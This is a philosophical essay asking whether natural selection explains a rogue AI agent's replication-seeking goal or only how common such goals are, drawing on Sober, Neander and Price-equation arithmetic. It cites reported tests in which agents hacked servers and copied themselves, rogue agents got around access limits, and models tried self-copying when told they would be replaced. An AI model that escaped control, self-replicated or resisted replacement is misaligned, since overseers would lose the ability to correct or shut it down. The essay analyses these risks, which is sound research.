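# Does selection explain an AI agent's goals, or only how common those goals are?

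## Two questions about an agent's goal, and the background they need

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that runs outside anyone's authority. Suppose investigators find one on a company's server, and nobody at the company installed it. They learn from its logs that for weeks it has been looking for other machines, copying its files onto them and starting new versions of itself there. When one route failed, it tried another.

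The investigators can ask why this agent has the goal of copying itself. If they find hundreds of similar agents, they can also ask why the goal is so common. Natural selection, the process Darwin used to explain how organisms come to fit their surroundings, clearly helps answer the second question. Agents that copy themselves leave more copies than agents that don't, so after a while they make up most of the agents there are to find. It is much less clear whether selection also helps explain why this particular agent has the goal. Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1980s about the same point in organisms, namely whether selection explains why an individual animal has its traits or only why those traits are common in its population.

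Few, if any, participants in this dispute have applied it to AI agents, so applying it here means extending their arguments rather than reporting their results.

An agent is an AI system that acts over many steps. A goal is a stable disposition to bring about some outcome across varied situations, so a single attempt at copying is not enough to count as one. An agent that backs up its own files because a user asked it to has made a copy, but it need not have a goal of making copies. A replication-seeking goal is a goal of making or preserving copies of oneself. The agent on the company's server looks like a candidate for having one because it made varied attempts over weeks.

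### Selection in a population of copies

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. The members of a population must differ in their traits (variation). Those differences must correlate with how well the members survive and reproduce. Offspring must also resemble their parents in those traits (heredity). The conditions don't require genes, or even life, so people can apply them to copied software.

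In an example with invented numbers, ten of a hundred agents have a replication-seeking goal. In each round, an agent with the goal leaves three copies and then stops running. An agent without it leaves only one, perhaps because its operator moves it to a new server. Every copy keeps the goal of the agent it came from. After one round, 30 of 120 agents have the goal, so its share has risen from 10% to 25%. The share reaches 50% in the second round, 75% in the third and 90% in the fourth, when 810 of 900 agents have the goal, even though no agent ever changed its goal.

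The arithmetic follows a simple rule. Write *p* for the share with the goal, *a* for the number of copies an agent with the goal leaves, and *b* for the number an agent without it leaves. Then

change in share = *p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) ÷ average number of copies per agent.

In the first round, the formula gives 0.1 × 0.9 × 2 ÷ 1.2, or 0.15. It is a special case of the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. Two of Lewontin's conditions appear in the formula. The share stays the same if every agent has the goal or none does, because *p*(1 − *p*) is then zero. It also stays the same if both kinds of agent leave equally many copies, because *a* − *b* is then zero.

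The assumption that copies keep the goal supplies heredity. If a coin toss decided whether each copy had the goal, the share with the goal would be about half after every round, no matter how often agents with the goal were copied.

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has proposed a stricter version, in which the trait itself must be part of the reason for the extra offspring. If the ten agents with the goal made more copies only because they happened to start on servers with plenty of free disk space, their share would rise just as fast, but the goal would not be the reason. Agents can also spread without having replication as a goal. One whose only goal is to finish a long calculation might fill spare machines with copies of itself to speed up the work.

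### What a copy inherits

An organism passes on little besides its genes. An agent has several parts that it might pass on, and heredity can hold for some but not others. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that largely determine how it responds to its input. The instructions, which engineers call the prompt, are text describing what the model should do. The memory is whatever the agent has stored while working, such as notes and files. The agent also includes the software that runs the model and lets it act on a computer, part of which is called the "harness".

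The clearest record of what agents pass on to their copies is *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, May 2026), in which agents installed working copies of themselves on other machines. The study counted the weights, software and prompt as the things to copy. In its longest chain of copies, each agent passed on the original prompt unchanged. The copies still differed, because the agents set up the new machines in their own ways and left different startup scripts and configuration files behind. Small differences like these count as variation in Lewontin's sense, but whether any of them affects how many further copies an agent leaves is a separate question.

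Some runs in the study fit the biological picture less well. Some agents downloaded the same model from a public website instead of sending their own weights. The Claude and GPT models could not copy their own weights, so they installed a different model, Qwen. The new agent then has a parent of sorts but has not inherited its weights. If Claude had a replication-seeking goal in its weights, the new agent would not have received it through them, though a goal written into the prompt could have been passed on.

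Memory can change from copy to copy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that when researchers at the AI company Anthropic let small models leave notes for later copies of themselves, success at one setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A chain of agents, each copied from the one before with or without changes, is called a lineage. A lineage can improve in this way without selection, because each copy can add something useful to what the next one reads even if every copy leaves exactly one successor.

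An agent can also change without being copied. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "misevolution" for two such changes: agents picking up unsafe shortcuts as their memory accumulates, and agents spreading security flaws by making and using harmful tools. Despite the name, neither has to involve selection among agents.

An agent's goal might come from training and be stored in the weights, come from a sentence in the prompt, or build up in the agent's notes. A given way of copying the agent will pass on the goal in only some of these cases, so it is worth asking early where the goal is stored.

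### Why this rather than that?

Much of the dispute over selection depends on what someone wants to know when they ask why. Suppose Maria took the bus to work on Tuesday. If someone asks why she took the bus rather than her car, the answer is that the car was at the garage. If they ask why she took the bus on Tuesday rather than working from home, as she usually does on Tuesdays, the answer is that she had a meeting at the office. Both answers are true, but neither answers the other question. Philosophers call questions of the form "why this rather than that?" contrastive questions.

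Someone who asks "Why does this agent have a replication-seeking goal?" could mean several things, depending on the alternative they have in mind. They could be asking why the agent has that goal rather than the goal of doing the company's bookkeeping, why the server holds an agent with that goal rather than a different agent without it, or why this same agent has the goal rather than existing without it. In the example of the hundred agents, selection clearly affects which agents are around to be found, but it is far from obvious that it has any bearing on the last question.

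The two sides disagree about that last contrast. On the negative view, selection explains why a trait is common, but not why an individual has the trait rather than that same individual lacking it. Elliott Sober gives the best-known argument for this view, comparing selection to admitting children to a room according to how well they read.

The positive view is that past selection can help explain why an individual has its traits. Karen Neander defended this view by arguing that selection among earlier individuals affects which traits arise later.

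Both views allow that an investigator can use facts about a population to predict the goal of one of its members. If 90% of the agents in a population have a replication-seeking goal, anyone who picks an agent at random and guesses that it has the goal has a 90% chance of being right. This kind of prediction is easy to confuse with explanation, but it doesn't explain how the agent came to have its goal.

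Suppose a company releases 900 agents and writes an instruction to preserve copies of themselves into 810 of them, and that this instruction gives those agents a lasting goal. No agent has copied itself yet, so selection has played no part. The share of agents with the goal is 90%, the same as when it resulted from four rounds of copying. A guess about a randomly chosen agent is therefore just as good, but the explanation is different. An investigator who finds that instruction in an agent's prompt has also made a good start on explaining the agent's goal, even without knowing how common the goal is.

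### How far self-copying has come

This discussion matters only if AI agents can copy themselves, and as recently as 2025 they mostly couldn't. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested five leading models and found that they posed no credible threat of self-replication, though they could do many of the steps involved and were improving quickly.

In tests that Air and colleagues had run by May 2026, agents broke into servers and installed complete working copies of themselves, and some of those copies did the same to further servers. One run started from a single prompt and reached three more machines, spread over three continents, in under three hours without human intervention. Most attempts failed. Among the models that anyone can download, the best produced a working copy in a third of its attempts, excluding runs in which it refused the task. The servers were also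 much easier targets than a well-defended company's would be. The following month, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reported that an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads itself from computer to computer, could move through an isolated test network.

Anthropic's own evaluations followed in October. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that models small enough to run on cheap household devices could not yet replicate themselves. These models could carry out many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them, while a larger open model, GLM-5.2, completed the full cycle in a simplified test. Zhou and Freeman estimated that small models would catch up with GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the past rate. They also estimated that copies on household devices would spread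 slowly, doubling in number over days, but would be hard to shut down.

Critics thought the test proved little. Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux project, objected that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines open. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), the model directing the copying also ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small to hold it. The open machines and the separate server limit what the test shows about ability, and Zhou and Freeman acknowledge both. The instruction to spread doesn't show that the models lacked the ability, but it means their success isn't evidence of a goal.

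Air and colleagues also distinguish between whether a system can replicate and whether it seeks to, and they measured only whether it can. Their agents copied themselves because the researchers told them to. They review other experiments that give some evidence on whether systems seek to replicate. In these, models sometimes tried to copy themselves when a test put them under pressure, for instance by telling them that they were about to be replaced. But UK AISI had seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations up to late 2025, and Air and colleagues thought in May 2026 that current systems might not yet have any lasting motivation to replicate. If that was right, those systems had no replication-seeking goals in the sense defined above, however well they could copy themselves on request.

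Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, found signs that AI agents outside the laboratory had used a web security service to get around limits on their internet access, and had tried three times to hack providers of public data. An agent can do all of this without copying itself.

None of these works reports an evolving population of rogue agents, and there seems to be no public record of one. The laboratory chains weren't evolving populations either. In the three-continent run, every copy received the same prompt, so the instruction to replicate never competed with a different one, and the researchers stopped the chain after the third copy.

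## Children admitted to a room for their reading: selection that changes no one

Sober (1984), in *The Nature of Selection*, imagined a room in which every child reads at third-grade level, roughly what American schools expect of an eight-year-old. A teacher might have worked with the children until they could all read that well, or a school might have tested many children and admitted only those who already could.

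Either story explains why all the children in the room read at third-grade level. But suppose someone asks why one of them, Sam, reads at that level rather than at first-grade level. If the teacher's lessons brought everyone up to the standard, they explain Sam's reading too. The admission test doesn't explain it, because Sam read at third-grade level before he walked in and would have gone on doing so if the school had turned him away. If the school had wanted only fourth-grade readers, it would have admitted other children instead of Sam, and he would read as well as he does now.

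The example works only if nobody studied for the test. If Sam's parents heard about the rule and spent the summer teaching him so he would get in, the rule is part of the reason he reads as he does. But the rule had this effect through his parents' plans and his lessons, before the school admitted anyone, and letting him into the room still changed nothing about his reading.

### Sorting things and changing them

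Sober built on a distinction that Lewontin, the biologist who set out the three conditions for selection, drew in *Darwin's Revolution*, a 1983 essay for The New York Review of Books. Lewontin described two ways a collection of things can change over time. In transformational change, the collection changes because every member goes through a similar change. The Harvard class of 1950 gets greyer and flabbier because its members do. In *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, Levins and Lewontin (1983) describe every star as going through the same life history, becoming a red giant, then a white dwarf, and finally burning out, so that the universe evolves because every star in it does.

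In variational change, the members of a group differ from one another and their proportions change. Lewontin's example is the housefly's resistance to the insecticide DDT. Random mutations had made some flies less sensitive to it. Spraying killed the sensitive flies, the resistant ones bred, and the species became resistant, although no fly needed to become more resistant during its life.

The same group can change in both ways. If the smokers in the class of 1950 died earlier than their classmates, the share of smokers among the survivors fell even if nobody quit smoking, and it fell further if some did.

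In Sober's terms, the teacher's lessons give a developmental explanation of the reading in the room, and the admission test gives a selectional one. The developmental explanation accounts for the group's reading by explaining each child's and adding up the results. The selectional explanation can't be broken down this way, because it accounts for the group's reading without explaining Sam's or any other child's. Sober therefore regards selectional explanations as irreducibly about populations.

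The admission rule explains why everyone in the room reads at a third-grade level, but it doesn't explain why Sam, one of the children there, reads at that level. Anyone who knows the rule and knows that Sam is in the room can deduce how well he reads, but a deduction isn't always an explanation. Cummins (1975) points out in *Functional Analysis* that one can deduce a building's height from the length of its shadow, though the shadow doesn't explain why the building is that tall. Likewise, Sam's presence in the room is good evidence of how well he reads but doesn't explain it, since he was admitted because he could already read at that level.

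Sober applied the same reasoning to giraffes. Selection may explain why the population consists of long-necked giraffes rather than other, shorter-necked ones, but it doesn't explain why any individual giraffe has a long neck. The second claim sounds absurd when put that way, and Helgeson (2015), in *There Is No Asymmetry of Identity Assumptions in the Debate over Selection*, warns that it is misleading without the contrast Sober intends. Sober means that selection doesn't explain why this particular giraffe has a long neck rather than lacking one. He can agree that selection explains why there is a long-necked giraffe here rather than a different, short-necked one.

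### Clocks, partners and protozoans

The same reasoning applies to objects. Suppose a collector buys only clocks that run slow in humid weather. The collector's taste explains why the shelves are full of such clocks, but not why any one of them runs slow. That depends on how its materials respond to moisture.

Witteveen (2019), who defends the negative view, gives another example in *Natural Selection and Contrastive Explanation*. Rose always chooses partners with blue eyes, and her current partner is Thom. Her preference explains why all her partners have had blue eyes, but Thom had blue eyes before she met him and would have had them even if she had preferred brown. On Witteveen's view, only inheritance and development can explain why an individual has its traits.

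The examples of collectors and choosy partners don't involve natural selection, so they can't settle what natural selection explains. Cummins had argued the point directly about organisms, nine years before Sober's book. He was arguing against the idea that what a part does can explain why an organism has it. Many freshwater protozoans, which are single-celled organisms, have a contractile vacuole, a small chamber that pumps out the water that keeps seeping in. Without it they would burst. Cummins denied that they have vacuoles because vacuoles helped their ancestors to survive.

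Cummins thought this misunderstood evolution. An organism has a vacuole if the genetic plan it inherits specifies one. Plans change through mutation, and an organism that inherits a changed plan will develop whatever the plan specifies, useful or not. If the change is useful, more organisms may inherit the plan in later generations, but this doesn't alter the plan. As Cummins put it, "natural selection cannot alter a plan, but it can trim the set." So selection may explain why there are still protozoans with vacuoles, but not why those protozoans have them.

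He also pointed to protozoans that live in the sea and have contractile vacuoles, even though they have the opposite problem with water. He argued that the explanation for the vacuole is almost certainly the same in both habitats, so it can't depend on what the vacuole does. But if the marine species descend from freshwater ones, both might have vacuoles because pumping out water helped their shared ancestors. The marine species show only that a vacuole can be present without now being useful for removing excess water. Its past usefulness may still be part of the explanation.

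The argument about plans is harder to answer. Having more offspring doesn't change an organism's genes. But Cummins considers the plans one at a time, while Neander's reply relies on cumulative selection, in which selection among existing plans affects which new ones appear later.

### An operator who deletes agents

The reading room example applies quite directly to AI agents. Suppose a researcher who studies self-copying runs a hundred agents on an isolated network. Ten of them have a replication-seeking goal, and she deletes the other ninety. The share of agents with the goal rises from 10% to 100%, but none of the ten survivors has changed. She could confirm this with checksums, short codes that almost certainly change if anything in an agent's files does. Each survivor's checksum would be the same just before and just after the deletion.

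If a colleague now asks her why the seventh agent has the goal, the deletion doesn't help her answer. She has to look at its training, its prompt and its notes, as she would have before deleting anything. She can explain why that agent is still running, partly by pointing out that it has the goal.

The same holds when people choose among models. If a company trains five versions of a model and releases the one that behaves best in tests, that choice explains why the public gets a well-behaved version. Explaining why that version behaves well would require finding how it differs from the other four and what in its training caused the difference.

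The answer changes if the agents learn of the rule, as it does with children who study for a test. An agent might read in a log that the researcher plans to delete every agent without the goal, and adopt the goal to avoid deletion. The rule would then help explain why the agent has its goal, even if the researcher never deleted any agents.

Deletion closely resembles the reading room because all the agents exist before anyone sorts them. Natural selection, as Witteveen notes, often involves reproduction, so many of the organisms around afterwards did not exist beforehand. The same is true when agents copy themselves. Unlike Sam, a new copy could not have had the trait before the sorting began, because it did not yet exist. Sober needed a further argument for such cases, and in 1995 he gave one based on an individual's descent from its parents.

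### Measuring the two kinds of change

Sorting agents and altering them can both make a goal more common. The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970, divides the change in a goal's share into a part for each. For one round of copying it is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) ÷ *w̄* + E(*w* × Δ*z*) ÷ *w̄*

The symbols have the following meanings.

- *z* is 1 for an agent that has the goal at the start of the round and 0 for an agent that doesn't.
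- *z̄* is the average of *z* over all the agents, which is the share with the goal. Δ*z̄* is the change in that share over the round.
- *w* is the number of copies an agent leaves. An agent that simply keeps running counts as one copy of itself, and a deleted agent leaves none.
- *w̄* is the average of *w*.
- Δ*z* is the average *z* of an agent's copies minus the agent's own *z*. It is 0 if the copies are like the original, and 1 if an agent without the goal leaves only copies that have it.
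- E is the average over all the agents present at the start.
- Cov is the covariance, which is positive if agents with the goal tend to leave more copies. To calculate it, average *w* × *z* over the agents and subtract *w̄* × *z̄*.

The covariance term (the part with Cov) measures sorting. The transmission term (the part with Δ*z*) measures how far copies differ from the agents they came from.

Suppose again that ten of a hundred agents have the goal. Those ten leave two copies each, the other ninety leave one each, and every copy keeps the goal of its original. Of the 110 agents that result, 20 have the goal, so the share has risen from 10% to 18.2%. The average number of copies, *w̄*, is 1.1. The average of *w* × *z* is 20 ÷ 100, or 0.2, and subtracting 1.1 × 0.1 gives a covariance of 0.09. Dividing by 1.1 gives 0.082, which is the entire rise. The transmission term is zero because Δ*z*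 is 0 for every agent.

Suppose instead that all hundred agents leave one copy each, and that the researcher retrains nine of the ninety that lack the goal so that they acquire it. The share of agents with the goal rises from 10% to 19%. The covariance is zero because every agent leaves the same number of copies. Δ*z* is 1 for the nine retrained agents and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.09. Since *w̄* is 1, the transmission term is also 0.09, which accounts for the whole rise.

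Both processes can also happen in one round. Suppose the ten agents with the goal leave two copies each, the other ninety leave one each, and the researcher retrains nine of those ninety copies to have the goal. Then 29 of 110 agents (26.4%) have it, up from 10%, and each term contributes 8.2 percentage points to the rise.

The equation fits Sober's distinction well. After the retraining, one can get the rise in the share by adding up the changes in the nine agents whose goals changed. (The retraining doesn't explain the goals of the original ten.) After the unequal copying, the share has risen almost as much, but no agent's goals have changed.

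A defender of the positive view can accept every step of this, because the equation starts from a population in which ten agents already have the goal. It doesn't include how they came to have it, which may have involved earlier rounds of selection. The arithmetic also doesn't settle what should count as explaining the goal of a new copy. Both sides can agree that a copy has the goal because its original had it, but disagree about whether the selection that favoured the original is also part of the explanation.

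The covariance can be positive even if the goal didn't cause the extra copying, as with the agents that happened to start on servers with plenty of disk space. Lewontin mentions traits that spread because their genes sit on the same chromosome as an unrelated gene that selection favours. Copying a model's weights likewise copies everything stored in them. If the ten agents left more copies because they were better at logging in to new machines, a goal stored in the same weights would spread along with that skill.

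### Why does an individual fit its surroundings?

The negative view can seem to leave out what Darwin most wanted to explain. According to Lewontin, Darwin had to account for both the diversity of organisms and how well they fit their surroundings. That fit had looked like evidence of a designer, and a designer is a good explanation for things that people make. In Cummins's example, a sundial has its upright piece because someone believed that the piece's shadow would show the time. But nobody designed the polar bear's fur, and if selection doesn't explain why a particular bear has thick fur either, the bear's fit to the Arctic starts to look like luck.

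Inheritance seems to explain why the bear has thick fur, but not why it has fur that suits its climate. Its parents passed on genes for thick fur, but parents with thin fur would have passed on genes for thin fur just as reliably.

Sober can answer that these are two separate questions with separate answers. A particular bear has thick fur because of the genes it inherited and the way it grew. Bears in the Arctic generally have fur that suits the climate because those with thinner fur left fewer young. Similarly, it is no coincidence that Sam's reading meets the school's standard, because the school would otherwise have turned him away, but the school's rule doesn't explain how he learnt to read. Lewontin describes Darwin's theory in much the same way, as one in which the species adapts through sorting among individuals.

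Sober can also accept that selection helps explain why this bear exists, since its ancestors might have died young without their thick fur. Witteveen grants this on behalf of the negative view, but holds that selection doesn't explain why an organism, given that it exists, has one trait rather than another. Someone who asks why the bear has thick rather than thin fur takes its existence for granted, so saying that the bear wouldn't otherwise exist doesn't answer their question.

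An agent can fit its surroundings too. In the self-replication tests described earlier, agents left different startup scripts on the machines they took over. Suppose investigators find an agent on a server that restarts every night, and its script relaunches it each time. The agent may have noticed the restarts and written the script to deal with them. Or it may have arrived with the script, while copies with other scripts never came back after the first restart. In that case, sorting explains why the agents still running on such servers have scripts that work there. To find out why this agent has this script, the investigators would need to trace the agent it came from and find out who or what wrote the script.

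Sober's answer is convincing for the script, which an agent could have written in one go before any sorting, but less convincing for the bear. Living in the Arctic takes thick fur, a layer of fat and many other traits, and a single mutation is unlikely to have produced them all. This bear could inherit the whole combination only because earlier bears had it, and Neander argues that selection partly explains why that combination existed.

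## A lottery that keeps matching numbers: how selection affects which traits arise

Neander argued this against Sober in 1988 and more fully in *Pruning the Tree of Life* (1995). She separates three questions that are easy to confuse when someone asks why an animal has a trait. The question of individual development is why this particular bear has thick fur. The persistence question is why some genetic plans for bears, once they existed, lasted and spread while others died out. The creation question is how those plans came to exist.

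Both sides agree that genes and growth explain how a trait develops and that selection explains why it persists. The obvious answer to the creation question, and the one Cummins gave, is mutation together with the reshuffling of genes in sexual reproduction.

Neander claims that selection helps answer the creation question by answering the persistence question. Every new plan is a change to a plan that some organism already has, so the plans that have persisted and spread affect which new ones mutation is likely to produce. Cummins may be right that selection only trims the set of plans, but that trimming affects which plans arise later.

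### Seven numbers from thirty

Neander illustrates the point with a lottery in which a player needs seven numbers, each between 1 and 30. Suppose a machine draws one ball for each of the seven places, always from the full thirty. The chance that all seven match is 1 in 30⁷, or 1 in 21.87 billion. At one attempt per second, a player would wait almost 700 years on average to win.

Neander mistakenly gave the odds as 1 in 656,100,000,000, or 1 in 30⁸, which are the odds of matching eight numbers rather than seven. If the machine doesn't put balls back during a draw, and the order matters, the odds of matching seven are 1 in 30 × 29 × 28 × 27 × 26 × 25 × 24, or 1 in 10,260,432,000. The mistake doesn't affect her argument, because a win is extremely unlikely either way.

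Suppose the machine keeps every ball that matches in its place and redraws only the others. The first draw has about a 21% chance of matching at least one number. Each place takes 30 draws on average to match, but all seven are tried at once, so the player waits only for the slowest. This cuts the average wait from billions of draws to about 77 if every place draws from all thirty numbers, or about 66 if the machine sets the matching balls aside and draws from those that remain.

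In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins called these two kinds of process single-step selection and cumulative selection. Single-step selection, such as admitting children to a room based on their reading ability, chooses among existing variants without affecting which variants arise later. In cumulative selection, variation and selection alternate, and each round changes which variants are likely to arise in the next.

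The difference helps explain why some early versions of the idea failed. The ancient writers Empedocles and Lucretius imagined that all sorts of creatures appeared at the beginning of the world and the monsters among them perished. Godfrey-Smith points out in *Evolution and Natural Selection* that their accounts included variation and selection but did not repeat the process. The survivors were not the starting point for another round of new creatures.

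The lottery is misleading in one respect, because its winning numbers are fixed in advance and the machine keeps a matching ball because of a later prize. Natural selection depends on a trait's present effects. Slightly thicker fur spreads among bears only if it helps them now, for instance by saving heat, and not because it is a step towards fur that suits the Arctic. Selection won't preserve a step that is useless at the time, and it removes a harmful one, making the eventual trait less likely.

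### Two genes in a hundred organisms

Neander also gives a genetic example, with 100 organisms that each have only one parent. One of their genes has versions A1 and A2, and another has versions B1 and B2. All 100 start with A1 and B1. An organism with both A2 and B2 would have a useful new trait.

Suppose a mutation gives A2 to one organism in a population of 100. If a B2 mutation then occurs in a random organism, it has a 1 in 100 chance of completing the combination. But if A2 is useful by itself and spreads until all 100 organisms have it, the next B2 mutation is certain to complete the combination. B2 mutations are no more frequent than before, but they now occur only in organisms that already have A2.

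She extends the argument to three stages, G1, G2 and G3, each of which arises from the one before. Selection for G1 increases the number of organisms in which G2 could arise, and selection for G2 does the same for G3. Suppose each change has a 1 in 10,000 chance at any birth. All three would occur together in only one birth in a trillion. But if G1 has spread, and its carriers have 10,000 young in each generation, G2 will arise about once a generation. Once G2 has spread as widely, G3 will arise about as often. Explaining G3 only by the last mutation leaves out why so many organisms existed in which that mutation could produce it.

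Godfrey-Smith reaches the same conclusion about the human eye. He adapts Neander's terms to distinguish two kinds of explanation. A distribution explanation takes a set of variants for granted and explains why some are common and others rare. An origin explanation explains how a population came to contain any individuals of a certain kind. Almost everyone accepts that selection can give distribution explanations. But selection seems at first to have no place in origin explanations, since, as the geneticist Hugo de Vries wrote in 1909, "in order to be selected, a change must first have been produced."

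Godfrey-Smith accepts de Vries's premise but not the conclusion that selection is only a sieve. He imagines a genetic background, X, that contains everything needed for an eye except one last mutation. X is rare at first. If selection makes X common, there are many more organisms in which that single mutation would produce an eye. Mutation is needed to make anything new, but it has almost no chance of making an eye without selection, so it is a mistake to explain origins by mutation alone.

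Selection usually plays this role only for traits that depend on many genes, or at least on a lot of DNA, a limit Godfrey-Smith credits to the philosopher Patrick Forber (2005). If a single change can produce a trait in any organism, whatever its other genes, then it doesn't matter which organisms selection has made common. The argument therefore works for eyes and brains but not for every small novelty.

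### An agent that needs two edits

The same arithmetic applies to AI agents if their goals can build up in steps. Suppose an agent acquires a replication-seeking goal only through two successive edits to its files. The first makes it save a backup of itself before risky work, which helps it survive more crashes. The second occurs by accident in 0.1% of copies and turns keeping copies into a lasting aim, but only in an agent that already has the first edit.

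If one agent has the first edit and makes one copy per round, the chance that the goal arises in a given round is 0.1%. If 100 agents have the first edit and each makes one copy per round, the chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The average wait falls from 1,000 rounds to between ten and eleven. Selection for backups could therefore make the goal much more likely to arise, even though no agent had been selected for having it.

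The chance of the goal arising depends on how many agents have the first edit, not on their share of the population. Suppose ten of a hundred agents have it, and a researcher deletes the other ninety. The share rises from 10% to 100%, but there are still only ten agents in which the second edit could produce the goal. If each makes one copy per round, the chance stays at about 1%. The deletion is single-step selection unless the survivors then multiply to replace the deleted agents. Once there are a hundred of them, the chance rises to 9.5%.

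Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about eyes, and adds that precursors can also become more numerous when the whole population is growing. After rabbits reached Australia, even many of the less fit ones multiplied. Likewise, a population of agents with plenty of spare machines might grow from 100 to 1,000 while the share with the first edit stayed at 10%. Growth rather than selection would then make the goal much more likely to arise, because 100 agents would have the first edit instead of ten. If machines are scarce, agents with the first edit can multiply only by displacing others, so selection matters more.

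The number of steps needed to produce the goal also matters. If one sentence in a prompt is enough to give any agent a replication-seeking goal, the sentence will work as well in an agent without backups as in one with them. Selection for backups would then not help the goal arise, although selection could still spread the goal afterwards. Forber's condition therefore matters for agents too. A goal that someone can write in one line depends less on a history of selection than one that requires several changes to an agent's weights, memory and software.

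### What Sober can accept

Sober answered Neander in *Natural Selection and Distributive Explanation* (1995). His answer rests on the distinction, which Witteveen also draws, between why an organism exists and why it has its traits. Sober compares this to ordering dessert, in a passage that Birch quotes in *The Negative View of Natural Selection* (2012). His sweet tooth explains why he ordered dessert and why the waiter brought him one. It doesn't explain why he has cake rather than ice cream.

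In a rejoinder the same year, *Explaining Complex Adaptations*, Neander defended her view for traits that need several genes. She argued that Sober's account works best for a trait that already exists and that a parent passes on. A bear can inherit a complex combination of genes only if that combination has arisen, and earlier selection is part of the reason it did. Denis Walsh replied in 1998 that Sober's argument covers these traits too, because changing only the selection wouldn't change an individual's genes.

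The agent example shows how someone can accept everything Neander says about the creation question and still side with Sober. Suppose selection has produced 100 agents with the first edit, and one of them makes a copy, agent 57, in which the second edit happens. The chance that the copying would introduce the second edit was 0.1%, and it would have been the same if agent 57's parent had been the only agent with the first edit. Selection made it much more likely that at least one agent would get the goal, but it didn't make the copying error more likely in agent 57.

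Selling more lottery tickets works the same way. With a million tickets sold rather than ten, someone is much more likely to win. But if Anna wins, the number of tickets sold doesn't explain why hers had the right numbers.

Neander could reply that agent 57 needed both edits to have its goal. It inherited the first, and selection may be why its parent was there to pass that edit on. Sober can accept this and still say that selection explains why agent 57 exists, while its parent's files and the copying error explain why it has the goal.

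Birch's definition of the negative view allows selection to explain how a type of trait originated as well as how common it is. Godfrey-Smith's example of the eye shows that selection can help explain why there are eyes at all. Neander must also claim that whatever helps explain the existence of a genetic plan helps explain why a particular bear has the trait the plan produces.

The further claim needs more than a chain of causes because, as the dessert example shows, a cause can be part of the chain leading to an outcome without explaining the contrast someone is asking about. Selection helped produce the plan, the bear inherited the plan, and the plan gave it thick fur. Without the earlier selection, there would probably have been no bear with this combination of genes. It doesn't follow that this same bear would have had thinner fur, and whether it could have depends on what makes it the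 same bear.

Neander's argument refutes the idea that selection only sorts traits that would have arisen anyway. It is less successful as an explanation of one individual's traits, because giving a trait more opportunities to arise doesn't by itself explain why a particular individual has it.

### When an agent designs its successor

In these examples, mutations and copying errors happen without regard to their usefulness, but Godfrey-Smith notes that natural selection can also work when new variants tend in a particular direction, even towards useful traits. An AI agent might deliberately rewrite its successor's prompt or retrain its weights, and could then make both of the edits described above at once. The goal could then arise without a population of agents that already had the first edit.

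*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this kind of evolution by replacing small, roughly reversible mutations with an infinite tree of possible programs. Each program leads to the successors it might design, each with its own probability. The tree runs one way, so no line of descent returns to an earlier point. A successor may have little in common with the program that designed it.

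People in the model decide how much computing power each program's successors get, which is the program's fitness, but they don't decide what the program designs. Harris treats design as a mechanical process that depends on the program and the computer it runs on, and sees no use here in attributing intentions to the program. The model is useful for Neander's question because its mathematics represents selection separately from the origin of new designs.

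Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 copies of a starting program each design one successor, and one successor in ten has the first change needed for a replication-seeking goal. Each successor of these 100 halfway programs has a 1% chance of having the goal. If people provide enough computing power for one successor per halfway program, they can expect one program with the goal. If they provide enough for ten successors each, they can expect ten. If they provide none, the goal won't arise by this route.

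Choosing how much computing power to provide affects how often the goal arises, as Neander would expect, but it doesn't change the 1% chance that any one successor will have it. That chance depends on what the halfway program tends to design, so an investigator who wants to know where the goal came from should look at that program.

The answer changes if the starting program can design the complete goal in one step. Rewarding halfway programs would then make no difference to how often the goal arises by the direct route. Selection might still help explain why the starting program was running, and perhaps how its ability to design successors developed. Godfrey-Smith describes something similar in people, whose brains are a product of selection but can plan and reason without trying out every idea at random. But if the program tends to give its successors a replication-seeking goal, the same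 dispute arises over whether selection explains why the program has that tendency.

### What happens to the population

Harris's results also show how selection differs when new designs keep appearing. Without new variants, the average fitness of a population can't fall. Each round, it rises by the variance in fitness (a measure of how much fitness differs between members) divided by the average. In the earlier example of a hundred agents, ten left three copies and ninety left one, so the average was 1.2 and the variance 0.36. The average therefore rises by 0.3 in the next round, to 1.5. It approaches 3, the highest number of copies any agent left at the start, but can't exceed it because exact copying adds no new designs.

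When programs design their successors, average fitness can rise above that of the fittest initial program, but it can also fall. In Harris's simplest example, each program designs only one successor, which may be less fit than its designer. Fitness could then fall towards zero, because there is no fitter alternative for selection to favour.

A program's immediate success can also be a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose program P has a fitness of 3, but it and all its descendants design only programs with a fitness of 1. Program Q has a fitness of 1, but it and its descendants design only programs with a fitness of 2. Starting from one copy of each, P's line grows to three programs and stays there. Q's line has one program after the first round, then two, four, eight and so on, so it overtakes P's in the third round. Harris measures long-run success with the lineage exponent, the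 average factor by which a program's line of descendants grows per generation in the long run. It is 1 for P and 2 for Q. A goal that makes an agent copy itself as much as possible now could therefore end up less common than one that leads it to design successors with higher fitness.

Harris's main result adds two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a "locked" copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only copies like itself. Under these conditions, almost the whole population ends up with a fitness close to the highest that any program in the tree can reach.

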